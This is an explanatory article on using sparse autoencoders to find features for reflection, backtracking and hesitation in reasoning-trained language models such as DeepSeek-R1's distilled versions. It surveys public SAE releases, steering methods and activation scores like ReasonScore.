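# Sparse autoencoder features for reflection and other reasoning behaviours in language models

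## What is a reflection feature, and how does a sparse autoencoder find one?

A reflection feature is a component of a language model's internal activations that becomes active when the model revisits an earlier step in its written reasoning. Researchers look for these features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Much of this work dates from 2025 and 2026 and uses models from the company DeepSeek, which published its reasoning model's weights and the reasoning text the model writes.

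*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example of that text. A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the question is how many bolts it takes in total. DeepSeek-R1 halves 2, adds the two amounts and gets 3. Then it writes, "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here." It rereads the phrase "half that much", again concludes that it refers to the blue fibre, and confirms that 2 + 1 "is indeed 3". It considers whether the phrase could mean half of the total, rejects this because the sentence does not support it, and answers 3.

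The check didn't change the answer. But after the word "wait", the model went from generating steps of the bolt calculation to generating a check of those steps, so something in its activations must have differed at that point. What was that difference, and can anyone locate it?

### Reasoning-trained models and their habits

A reasoning-trained model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before its answer. The training uses either reinforcement learning or another model's output. DeepSeek-R1 is one such model. OpenAI's o1 came earlier, but OpenAI kept its traces and training recipe private, so outsiders had little to study until R1 appeared in January 2025.

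The habit of checking seems to have emerged without being explicitly rewarded. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary model, R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was placed between the right markers. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reasoning traces grew longer, and checks and alternative approaches became more common in them. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent, which the paper calls an "aha moment".

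R1's own training was more guided. DeepSeek first trained it on curated examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 more reasoning examples, trained the base model afresh on those and 200,000 others, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Human annotators had corrected some of the early examples. Marjanović and colleagues therefore warn that R1's human-sounding patterns may owe a good deal to data curation.

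Most people who study the internals of such a model use a distilled version, a smaller model trained on R1's traces. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists six of them, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, built on the open model families Qwen and Llama. They are far easier to study than R1, which has 671 billion parameters. They also learned to write "wait" from R1's traces, which matters when interpreting a feature that closely follows that word.

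The distilled models behave differently from ordinary ones. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) gave 100 tasks to five distilled models and five ordinary ones and had GPT-4o label every sentence. The distilled models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and spent a larger share on expressing uncertainty and backtracking. Both groups spent a similar share on plain deduction.

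Researchers classify these behaviours differently. Venhoff and colleagues have a class for backtracking but none for reflection. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, sort the features they find into uncertainty, exploration and reflection. Four terms cover both schemes. The examples below come from the robe problem and a second R1 trace, in which the model counts the ways to seat eight people at a round table when three want to sit together.

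| Behaviour | What happens in the trace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | The model expresses doubt or a provisional judgement | Robe: "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems" |
| Reflection, or verification | The model re-examines or checks an earlier step | Robe: it works out 2 + 1 again |
| Backtracking | The model abandons its current line and tries another | Seating: it starts on a new formula, drops it and turns to an example |
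| Exploration of alternatives | The model considers another method or reading, with or without giving up the first | Seating: it fixes one person's chair and counts again |

These definitions describe only what appears in the text, so behaviour can meet them without being useful. In the seating trace, R1 reached the correct answer, 720, early. It then tried other methods, got 240 and later 480, and kept returning to approaches it had already compared. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination. They doubt that it amounts to the monitoring a person does, because R1 re-examines points it has just confidently confirmed.

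The same word can also introduce different behaviours. "Wait" begins a successful check in the robe trace, but in the seating trace R1 writes "Wait, perhaps not" as it abandons a half-written formula.

### Concepts as directions

All these models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into logits, which are the scores for each candidate next token. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of R1, the vector has 4,096 numbers. Its value at a given layer and token is called an activation.

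Much research suggests that models store concepts as directions in this space. On this view, the more strongly a concept is present, the further the vector extends along that concept's direction, whatever else the vector contains. If reflection works like this, the activations around "Wait, let me make sure" should have a large component along a particular direction, and the activations around "2 plus 1" should not.

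The hard part is finding the direction. Each of the model's neurons supplies a candidate direction, because it adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). But *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that neurons are the wrong unit because many of them respond to mixtures of unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by making each concept a combination of several neurons.

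Researchers disputed this premise in late 2026. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

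Galichin and colleagues worked from the older view, and so trained an SAE.

### How the autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation x, turns it into a long list of numbers f that are nearly all zero, and rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second line is the decoder, which produces the reconstruction x̂. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, a direction in the residual stream. A feature consists of one of these columns, which is what the feature adds to the stream, and its number in f, which is how strongly the feature is present on this token.

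The dictionary has many more entries than x has numbers. Galichin and colleagues use 65,536 entries for 4,096 numbers, a factor of 16. With that much room the SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything, so training minimises a sum of two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖W_dec,i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises each active feature in proportion to its strength, so training tends to find accurate reconstructions that use few features. The penalty includes the length of each column, ‖W_dec,i‖, because training could otherwise reduce it almost to zero by making every fᵢ tiny and every column long. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

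The sparsity penalty increases with the size of the activations, so it also shrinks them below the values that would best reconstruct the input. A Top-K autoencoder avoids this by keeping the K largest numbers in f and setting the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, though training usually includes an auxiliary loss term to reduce the number of entries that never become active. A drawback is that K is the same for every token, so a comma gets as many active features as a "wait" where the model changes course in its reasoning.

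A toy case shows both variants at work. Suppose activations have three numbers and the dictionary has five entries, each of length 1:

| Entry | Direction | Its product with x = (3, 4, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 6 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −2.4 |

In this example, the encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, which gives the last column. Top-K with K = 2 keeps entries 3 and 4. The decoder then computes 6 × (0, 0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 6), which equals x.

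ReLU alone would remove only entry 5 and leave four entries active, and their sum, (6, 8, 6), overshoots x. Adding a bias b_enc of −4 to entries 1 and 2 takes them to −1 and 0, so ReLU sets both to zero and the same two entries, 3 and 4, remain. Entries 1, 2 and 3 could also rebuild x, with strengths 3, 4 and 6, but the penalty would be higher because their activations total 13, compared with 11 for entries 3 and 4.

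Two numbers describe how well a real SAE does. L0 is the average number of features active at once on a token, which is 2 in the toy case. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation and the sums run over many tokens. Galichin and colleagues report an L0 of 85 and an explained variance of 84.2%. So about one entry in 770 is active on a typical token, and just under a sixth of the variation falls outside the dictionary altogether.

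That remainder may contain information the model needs. Shu and colleagues cite an OpenAI result in which errors of this kind degraded a model about as much as cutting its pretraining compute to a tenth. If part of what distinguishes reflection lies in the remainder, no feature will capture it.

The SAE is trained on activations without labels for reflection or anything else, and it produces a dictionary of tens of thousands of numbered but unnamed directions. To find a reflection feature, researchers then score these directions, read the passages where the high scorers are most active, and decide what to call them. Every feature name is therefore a hypothesis about what the feature represents.

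### Steering with a feature

One way to test such a hypothesis is to add the feature to the residual stream while the model writes and see what changes. This is steering. Galichin and colleagues use the formula

x′ = x + γ · f_max · W_dec,i

where f_max is the largest activation of feature i over a sample of text and γ is the steering strength. Multiplying by f_max puts features on a common scale, since an activation of 5 may be enormous for one and routine for another. A negative γ pushes the other way.

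In the toy case, suppose that entry 4's largest activation anywhere is 10. With γ = 2, the formula adds 2 × 10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (12, 16, 0), and x goes from (3, 4, 6) to (15, 20, 6). The component along entry 4 rises from 5 to 25, two and a half times the most the model ever produced by itself. Real steering also goes outside the natural range. Galichin and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 8 on ten features, found that 1 to 3 worked best, and settled on 2, so they add twice the feature's observed maximum whether or not it was already active. If this changes the trace, it proves that the direction can influence the text, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at its ordinary strength.

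The formula adds to x itself rather than to the reconstruction x̂, so the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture stays in place. It also works with any direction, including a contrastive-mean direction, which is the average activation on text showing a behaviour minus the average on text without it. Venhoff and colleagues use a close variant that subtracts the average over their whole dataset instead.

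### Firing, causing and representing

Suppose some entry is strongly active at "Wait, let me make sure". Anyone who calls it a reflection feature is making at least one of three claims, and each claim needs different evidence.

The weakest claim about a reflection feature is that it fires when the model reflects, meaning that its activation is high where the model checks a step and low elsewhere. Anyone with enough reasoning traces and a way to mark the checks can establish this by counting how often the feature fires inside and outside the marked passages.

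A stronger claim is that increasing the feature's activation causes reflection. If so, adding the feature's direction to R1's activations just after it has written "3 bolts in total" should make the model go back and check the sum. If the steered trace contains more instances of "wait" but no more checking, the feature causes the model to write the word without causing it to reflect.

The third claim is that the feature represents reflection, meaning that it activates when the model checks its work, whatever words the model uses. Such a feature would stay active if R1 had written "the phrase must mean the blue fibre, so the total stands", without the word "wait", but it would not activate on "wait for me at the station".

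Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, base their definition of a genuine reasoning feature on this third claim. The feature must activate reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text. It must not activate on non-reasoning text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore". It must also stay about as active when the reasoning is reworded without changing its logic. A detector for the word "wait" shows why the first condition is not enough. It would separate reasoning from ordinary text very well, and amplifying it could make the model write "wait" more often and change the style of what follows, but it would not represent reflection or backtracking.

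Ma and colleagues call their definition intentionally strict. It requires a single feature to cover the behaviour in every wording. A model might instead spread reflection over a dozen features, each tied to one way of phrasing a check. Each feature would then fail the test, even if the group as a whole tracked reflection closely.

The definition also doesn't require a feature to cause reflection, since all its conditions concern when the feature activates. Amplifying a feature that meets every condition could still leave the reasoning trace unchanged, if the later layers don't use its direction.

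## Which autoencoders for reasoning models are public, and what were they trained on?

Testing any of these claims requires an SAE for a reasoning-trained model. Training an SAE means running the model over many millions of tokens and collecting its activations, so a published SAE saves outside researchers most of the work.

The interpretability company Goodfire is the only group that has released SAEs for R1 itself. It announced two in 2025, in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. Other groups trained theirs on distilled versions of R1. Galichin and colleagues, of the AIRI institute in Moscow, used the 8-billion-parameter Llama version. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University used the same model for its collection *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill*, and so did the developers who publish as qresearch, for a single SAE. The research group EleutherAI used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen version.

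| Release | Model | Layer | Dictionary entries | L0 | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, general | R1 (671B) | 37 | – | – | Goodfire's own reasoning dataset |
| Goodfire, maths | R1 (671B) | 37 | – | – | OpenR1-Math |
| Galichin and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 65,536 | 85 | Half LMSYS-Chat-1M, half OpenThoughts-114K |
| OpenMOSS | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15 and others | 32,768 | – | OpenR1-Math, SlimPajama, or half of each |
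| EleutherAI | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10 and others | about 65,000 | 32 | FineWeb-Edu |
| qresearch | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | – | 93 | LMSYS-Chat-1M |

Dashes mark figures missing from the release pages. qresearch's list of its releases, *SAEs*, also includes an autoencoder for layer 48 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama version.

The training texts differ a great deal. OpenR1-Math contains reasoning traces that R1 generated for maths problems, and OpenThoughts-114K contains R1 traces for maths, science, code and puzzles. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations between people and chatbots. SlimPajama and FineWeb-Edu are mainly web text.

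Goodfire published its custom dataset along with the SAEs. It listed five example features from the general SAE, including 15204 and 24186, and reported that its SAEs had learned features for behaviours such as backtracking. The first upload of what Goodfire calls the "logic" SAE, apparently the general one, was wrong. Goodfire replaced it on 17 April 2025, so copies downloaded before then are incorrect.

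OpenMOSS's release is the largest of these and has almost no documentation. It has three versions, each trained on 800 million tokens. One used only OpenR1-Math, one used only SlimPajama, and one used 400 million tokens from each. An SAE with 32,768 entries for a 4,096-number activation takes about 1.07 GB at four bytes per number, so the release's total size of 103 GB matches 96 SAEs, or one for each of the model's 32 layers in each version.

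The settings appear on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. These SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets activations below it to zero. Unlike Top-K, this lets the number of active features vary from token to token. The site lists SlimPajama as the dataset even for the layer-15 SAE whose folder name specifies no SlimPajama data. The folder name is probably more reliable.

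EleutherAI's loading example is for an SAE that reads the output of a layer's MLP (the block that contains the layer's neurons) rather than the residual stream. Its features therefore describe what that block adds, which may be only part of what the model carries forward.

### Why the training text matters

An SAE's dictionary has a limited number of entries, and training favours those that most reduce reconstruction error over the whole text. As an invented example, suppose a backtracking direction is strongly present on one token in 100 in R1's traces but only one in 100,000 in chat logs. An entry for that direction would then remove about 1,000 times less error per token in chat logs than in the traces, so an SAE trained on chat logs would reduce error more by using the entry for recipe requests or Python indentation.

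qresearch's 8B SAE was trained on the distilled model's activations on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of conversations from 2023. The dataset predates R1, so it contains none of R1's reasoning traces. Because the model was processing existing conversations rather than generating its own text, the activations would seldom have come from it checking its own reasoning. The SAE could easily have learned a feature for the word "wait", but it is much less likely to have learned one for reflection.

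Galichin and colleagues took an SAE trained on ordinary Llama-3.1-8B with SlimPajama text. They continued its training on the distilled model, first with SlimPajama and then with reasoning traces. At each stage they looked for counterparts of 46 features that they had judged by hand to show uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They counted a feature as a counterpart if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction.

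With the distilled model and web text, none of the 46 features appeared. After training on reasoning traces, 51% did. In a wider set of 200 features that scored highly on cue words, the share rose from 9% to 73%. The model stayed the same, so most of the change must come from the new text and the extra training on it.

The comparison favours SAEs trained on traces, though, because the 46 features came from an SAE whose training data was half traces, and the researchers chose them by how they behaved on traces. An SAE trained on web text might have a reflection feature that points in a somewhat different direction and so falls below the 0.7 threshold.

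A second comparison uses the same model and problems for both SAEs. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two Top-K SAEs on layer 13 of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, each with 65,536 dictionary entries and K = 20 after an initial period with larger values. They trained one on text in which the model reasons through problems from DeepMath-103K, a maths dataset. For the other, they forced the model to leave its reasoning trace empty and write only the solution.

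The strongest feature in the trace-trained SAE, 4416, is highly active where the model writes that it is confused or that an approach isn't working. Cheng and colleagues describe it as a feature for exploratory reasoning and self-correction, but it also responds to plain arithmetic, such as the squaring of 8.97. The strongest feature in the other SAE, 10770, is most active on LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas. Cheng and colleagues measured each SAE on its own kind of text, and used different batch sizes and amounts of data, so the comparison doesn't separate differences in the SAEs' features from differences in the text they were measured on.

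Trace length may matter too. Cheng and colleagues collected 108 million tokens from about 103,000 problems in sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly one sequence per problem. Galichin and colleagues and OpenMOSS also use 1,024-token windows. But Galichin and colleagues' model generated an average of 3,900 tokens on the MATH-500 benchmark and 12,400 on AIME 2024. If a window starts partway through a trace, the model may process a check without the step it refers to. If every window starts at the beginning of a trace, the SAE isn't trained on any checks after the first 1,024 tokens.

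Even when a dictionary is trained on reasoning traces, only a minority of its features relate to reflection. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained a related kind of dictionary that covers only what reasoning training changed. They kept the base model's MLPs and added a small sparse network, called an adapter, beside each one to account for the difference between it and the reasoning-trained model's MLP. They trained the adapters on 50,000 traces, about 380 million tokens, from Alibaba's reasoning-trained model QwQ-32B.

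They then had a language model classify the features of the adapter for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. About 48% looked like general language features and 37% concerned technical content in maths, science or code. Only 9% related directly to the distinctive behaviours of reasoning models. The code and trained adapters are public for both this model and QwQ-32B. The adapter for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has 8,192 entries in each of the model's 28 layers, and the one for QwQ-32B has 16,384 in each of 64 layers.

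All these dictionaries take activations from single tokens as input. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) instead averaged activations over each sentence of a reasoning trace before training its SAEs.

### What a web-trained dictionary finds

EleutherAI's SAEs were trained only on web text. *Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, examines what they detect in reasoning traces. It ran R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 32 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, with up to 400 tokens per response, then encoded layers 5, 10 and 20 and kept the 32 strongest features.

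At first the special tokens that open the prompt dominated the results, so the author left the prompt out. Three layer-10 features then stood out because they responded to words the model often uses while reasoning. Feature 32456 was a top feature in 28 of the 32 responses, 6252 in 14 and 31146 in 10. Another layer-10 feature, 1038, was a top feature in all 32, but the tokens that activated it had no obvious theme.

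The post presents these results as preliminary, with no formal statistical validation. They don't show that training on web text is enough to produce reflection features. A model reasoning in a conversational style often writes "okay" and "hmm", and an autoencoder trained on web pages can have features for such words. The study didn't test the features on the same words in ordinary text, so they may respond to the words themselves rather than to reflection.

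The post may also apply its SAEs to the wrong activations. It describes encoding the model's hidden states (the residual stream), but EleutherAI's loading example is for an SAE on MLP outputs. If the post's SAEs were also trained on MLP outputs, the feature activations don't have their intended meaning.

### Releases since late 2025

The large suites that followed cover newer models but mostly don't cover reasoning traces. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, covers the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has 14 groups of SAEs on seven models, with an SAE for every layer. Each SAE has between 32,000 and 128,000 dictionary entries, with K set to 50 or 100. Six of the models are base models, and Qwen3.5-27B is instruction-tuned. All the text used to train the SAEs came from Qwen's pretraining data.

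In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which can write a reasoning trace when the user turns that mode on. However, they trained the SAEs on web text from FineWeb-Edu rather than on reasoning traces, and the SAEs for the 8B model cover only layers 0 to 8. They promised to release the weights "in the coming months".

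Individual researchers have done more for reasoning-trained models:

- Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* page hosts SAEs by Andy Arditi for OpenAI's open reasoning model of that name, from September 2025, with about 131,000 entries.
- Neuronpedia's *qwen3-32b* page has an SAE by Adam Karvonen for layer 32 of Qwen3-32B, from May 2026, with about 65,000 entries.
- *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* is an SAE trained on 200 million tokens that comes with a labelled catalogue of reasoning features.
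- A Hugging Face user, daMS2005, in *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, covers layers 7, 15, 23 and 31 of the reasoning-trained version of Olmo 3, with 131,072 or 163,840 entries.

The Olmo release shows that a model's name isn't enough to identify what its SAEs were trained on. The model was trained for reasoning, but the SAEs were trained on its activations over text from Dolma, a pretraining collection, and examples of instruction following, in passages of up to 8,192 tokens. Training used only about 20 million activations per layer, a fiftieth of the token count for Galichin and colleagues' SAE, and the features have no labels. A similarly named release, decoderesearch's *Olmo-3 SAEs for use with the SAELens library*, covers the 7B base model instead.

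### Can a base model's SAE stand in?

The large suites would be much more useful for studying reasoning models if SAEs carried over from a base model to its reasoning-trained version. Earlier tests on other kinds of fine-tuning gave mixed results. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* replaced the activations of chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B with reconstructions from the base models' SAEs. The chat models predicted text about as well as they did with SAEs trained on their own activations, though the post reports exceptions.

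An autoencoder trained on a base model can fit a finetuned version poorly when the finetuning is more specialised. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* found that an SAE for Gemma-2b did significantly worse on a version tuned for code, while one for Mistral-7B still worked reasonably well on a version tuned for maths. Transfer was better when the base and finetuned models had more similar activations.

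Neither post reports tests on a reasoning-trained model, and their measures average over all tokens. An SAE could reconstruct most of a trace well and still have no feature for the moments when the model backtracks. Galichin and colleagues' results suggest this is a real risk, since their SAE for base Llama, trained on web text, had no counterpart to any of the 46 features.

### What an outsider can do with them

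R1 is too large for most people to run, since its weights alone take 671 GB of memory at one byte per parameter, and the SAE is of little use without R1's activations. Goodfire therefore published databases of the passages on which each feature is most active. Anyone can use them to see what feature 15204 responds to most strongly and propose a name for it. But these passages don't show how often a feature fires where no reflection is taking place. Testing whether a feature stays active when a check is reworded, or steering R1 as Goodfire did, requires running the model.

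Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an SAE trained on activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning-trained model with a trillion parameters, but the post offers no download. The company collected activations for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 TB when compressed. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, so collecting the whole set would take about 60 hours on one machine or six hours on ten.

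The 8B Llama distillation is far more practical to study than the 70B version, whose weights take about 140 GB and so need several GPUs. The 8B weights take about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, and an SAE with 65,536 entries adds about 2 GB, so a single large GPU can run both. Outside researchers can count feature activations, reword reasoning traces and steer the model. They can also use OpenMOSS's three SAE versions to test the effect of training text directly, because the model, layer and dictionary size can be held constant.

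People without a GPU can browse OpenMOSS's features, or search them by label, on Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1* pages. For gpt-oss-20b, they can also run their own text through the model with Neuronpedia's API. Language models wrote the labels. GPT-4o-mini, for example, described feature 785 in layer 15 as responding to "mathematical or combinatorial expressions related to series and sets". According to Neuronpedia, the feature pages for this release draw on excerpts of only 128 tokens, so a reader may see the word "wait" without the step that the model went back to check.

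## How do activation scores pick out reasoning features?

Researchers shortlist an SAE's features with activation scores. Most of these scores compare a set of tokens that should contain the behaviour of interest with a set that should not, and a feature ranks highly if it is more active on the first set. Choosing the two sets is the hard part, because reasoning traces run to millions of tokens and nobody has labelled every place where the model checks its work.

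Galichin and colleagues use cue words instead of such marks. They hypothesize that words like "wait" and "maybe" coincide with doubt, checking or a change of approach inside the model. Features active around these words are therefore candidate reasoning features. Their score, ReasonScore, starts from a list of ten such words.

### Choosing the cue words

The list comes from OpenThoughts-114K, which has both R1's traces and formal reference solutions to the same problems. For each word, Galichin and colleagues subtracted its frequency in the reference solutions from its frequency in the traces, then sorted the words by the difference. Words about the problem itself, such as "triangle", should roughly cancel out, leaving at the top the words that R1 adds to the formal steps.

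They cut the list where the differences levelled off, then dropped any word that is very common in Google Books, a large corpus of printed English. Without this filter, "the" or "is" could rank highly just because R1 writes full sentences where a reference solution has formulas.

The researchers made the final choice by hand, picking the ten words they thought best captured reasoning. They were guided by their own reading of traces and by education research on exploratory talk, in which people think aloud and probe each other's ideas. Khamadeev and Galichin (2025), in *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models*, give "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as typical examples. The original paper links "perhaps" to uncertainty, "however" to reflection and "alternatively" to exploration.

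### From words to a score

The simplest version of the score compares a feature's activation on the cue words with its activation on all other tokens. Galichin and colleagues widened this to include the two tokens before each cue word and the three after, because a feature involved in a change of course might become active just before or after the word. They computed the score on 10 million tokens from OpenThoughts-114K.

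Let μᵢ(near) be feature i's average activation on tokens inside the windows, and μᵢ(far) its average on all the others. Dividing each average by the total for all features gives two shares:

sᵢ(near) = μᵢ(near) / Σⱼ μⱼ(near)

sᵢ(far) = μᵢ(far) / Σⱼ μⱼ(far)

sᵢ(near) is feature i's share of the total activation near cue words. With 65,536 features, the average share is about 0.000015.

Subtracting sᵢ(far) from sᵢ(near) would already give a usable ranking, but a feature that detects only the word "wait" could come out near the top. The score therefore includes a measure of how evenly the feature responds to the different cue words. For each cue word w, let pᵢ(w) be the feature's average activation in the windows around w, divided by the sum of these averages over all n cue words. The normalised entropy is

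Hᵢ = −(1 / log n) Σ pᵢ(w) log pᵢ(w)

It equals 1 if the feature is equally active around every cue word and 0 if it is active around only one. Because pᵢ(w) uses averages rather than totals, a frequent word such as "wait" doesn't count for more than a rare one. The full score is

ReasonScoreᵢ = sᵢ(near) · Hᵢ^0.7 − sᵢ(far)

The larger the exponent, the stronger the penalty for unevenness. Galichin and colleagues chose 0.7 as a reasonable default, but acknowledge that both the exponent and the window size need further testing.

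As an invented example, take the four cue words "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however", and three features that each have a share of 0.004 near them and 0.0005 elsewhere:

| Split across the four words | H | H^0.7 | ReasonScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.0040 − 0.0005 = 0.0035 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.0030 − 0.0005 = 0.0025 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0.0005 = −0.0005 |

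All three features would score 0.0035 without the entropy term. The term lowers the score of the feature that responds only to "wait" to below zero, and below that of any feature that is never active.

Real "wait" detectors will seldom score that low, because the windows overlap. In "Wait, maybe", the window around "maybe" reaches back two tokens, so it includes "wait". If a tenth of the detector's split came from "maybe" through this overlap, its entropy would be 0.23 and its score about 0.0009.

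### What the entropy term can't rule out

A feature can respond evenly to all the cue words and still respond only to wording. For example, a feature that detects the comma after an opening adverb would be active in "Wait,", "However," and "Alternatively,", all inside the windows, and would have high entropy without any connection to reflection. A feature for contrast words could also score highly. It might be just as active on "however" in a newspaper, but the score wouldn't show this because both token sets used to compute it come from the same reasoning dataset.

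The entropy term can also penalise the features researchers want. A feature for reflection alone should be more active around "wait" than around "maybe", which more often signals uncertainty. That unevenness lowers its score, as in the table's second row. A feature for something all the cue words share, such as a conversational tone, avoids this penalty.

The window causes a similar problem. When R1 writes "Wait, let me make sure" in the robe problem, the window around "wait" ends at "me", if each word and comma is one token. R1 rereads the question after that, so the rereading counts as text away from the cue words unless another one appears. A feature that stays active throughout the check therefore scores lower than an otherwise identical feature that switches off after three tokens. A feature also scores lower if it activates on a check with no cue word, such as "the phrase must mean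 the blue fibre".

The score is a difference rather than a ratio, so features with large activations tend to score higher. A feature with a share of 0.010 near cue words and 0.006 elsewhere scores 0.004 if its entropy is 1. Another feature with a share of 0.0035 near cue words and 0 elsewhere scores at most 0.0035, although it is far more selective.

### From 200 features to 46

Galichin and colleagues kept the top 0.3% of features by score (those above the 0.997 quantile), or about 200 of the 65,536. They chose this cutoff after looking at how the scores were distributed. The same rule would select about 200 features from any dictionary of this size, even one with no reflection features, so being selected is only a reason to examine a feature more closely.

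The researchers then inspected all 200 by hand. For each feature, they looked at passages from OpenThoughts-114K where it was active and at its effect on the model's logits. A feature had to meet three criteria:

- When the feature is active, the relevant concept is reliably present in the context.
- The feature is active in varied examples of reasoning tasks.
- The feature affects logits in an interpretable way that corresponds to reasoning.

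Forty-six features passed, or 23% of the shortlist. Examples include feature 61104 for uncertainty, 25953 for exploration, and 4395 and 46691 for reflection. The researchers couldn't confidently classify the other 154, whose activation patterns were ambiguous, but say some of these may also contribute to reasoning.

A person reading the passages can see whether a check really follows the word "wait", which the score doesn't measure. But the first criterion only requires reflection to be present when the feature is active, so a feature could meet it and still be inactive during most of the model's checks. The passages also came from a reasoning dataset, so a reader couldn't tell from them whether a feature was active on the same words in ordinary text.

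The logit criterion may even favour features for cue words, because the effect of raising the logit of "wait" is easy to interpret. A feature that helps later layers compare two results without making any particular word more likely could fail the criterion, even though it is closer to reflection.

Galichin and colleagues also used GPT-4o to describe the 46 features by their effects. They steered the model with each feature at strengths from −4 to 4 and had GPT-4o explain, from the resulting texts, what the feature changed. The explanations fell into nine named groups and a mixed group of five features. One group covers self-correction and backtracking, and another covers numerical accuracy and validation. Others cover edge-case handling, logical organisation and "semantic elaboration", which are harder to match with uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

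This evidence is independent of the word list, since GPT-4o judged the effects of steering rather than where the feature was active. However, the steering strengths went up to 4, above the range of 1 to 3 that worked best in the team's other tests, so some of the changes GPT-4o described may come from pushing the activations too far.

### Scores that compare whole passages

Some simpler scores don't use cue words. Researchers run the model on reasoning text and on ordinary text, then look for the features whose activations differ most between the two. Ma and colleagues use three such scores to select candidate features, then try to falsify the claim that these features capture reasoning.

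They sampled 1,000 texts from each source and cut them to 64 tokens. Their reasoning text came from s1K-1.1, which has hard maths problems with detailed traces, or from General Inquiry Thinking Chain-of-Thought, which has questions on many subjects with written reasoning. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of general web text. For each passage x, they kept only the feature's highest activation on any token t:

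aᵢ(x) = maxₜ fᵢ(x, t)

With this measure, a passage that contains "wait" five times doesn't automatically count for more than a passage that contains it once.

Their main score is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in units of standard deviation. With R for reasoning passages and N for ordinary ones,

dᵢ = (āᵢ,R − āᵢ,N) / s

s² = [(n_R − 1)s_R² + (n_N − 1)s_N²] / (n_R + n_N − 2)

where n is the number of passages in each group and s_R and s_N are the feature's standard deviations in them. The second score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a random reasoning passage has a higher value than a random ordinary passage:

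AUCᵢ = P(aᵢ,R > aᵢ,N)

A value of 0.5 means that the feature doesn't separate the two groups, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The third score is the frequency ratio:

FreqRatioᵢ = (freqᵢ,R + 0.01) / (freqᵢ,N + 0.01)

Here freq is the share of passages in which the feature's highest activation exceeds a small threshold. Adding 0.01 to the numerator and denominator prevents division by zero when a feature never exceeds that threshold in ordinary text.

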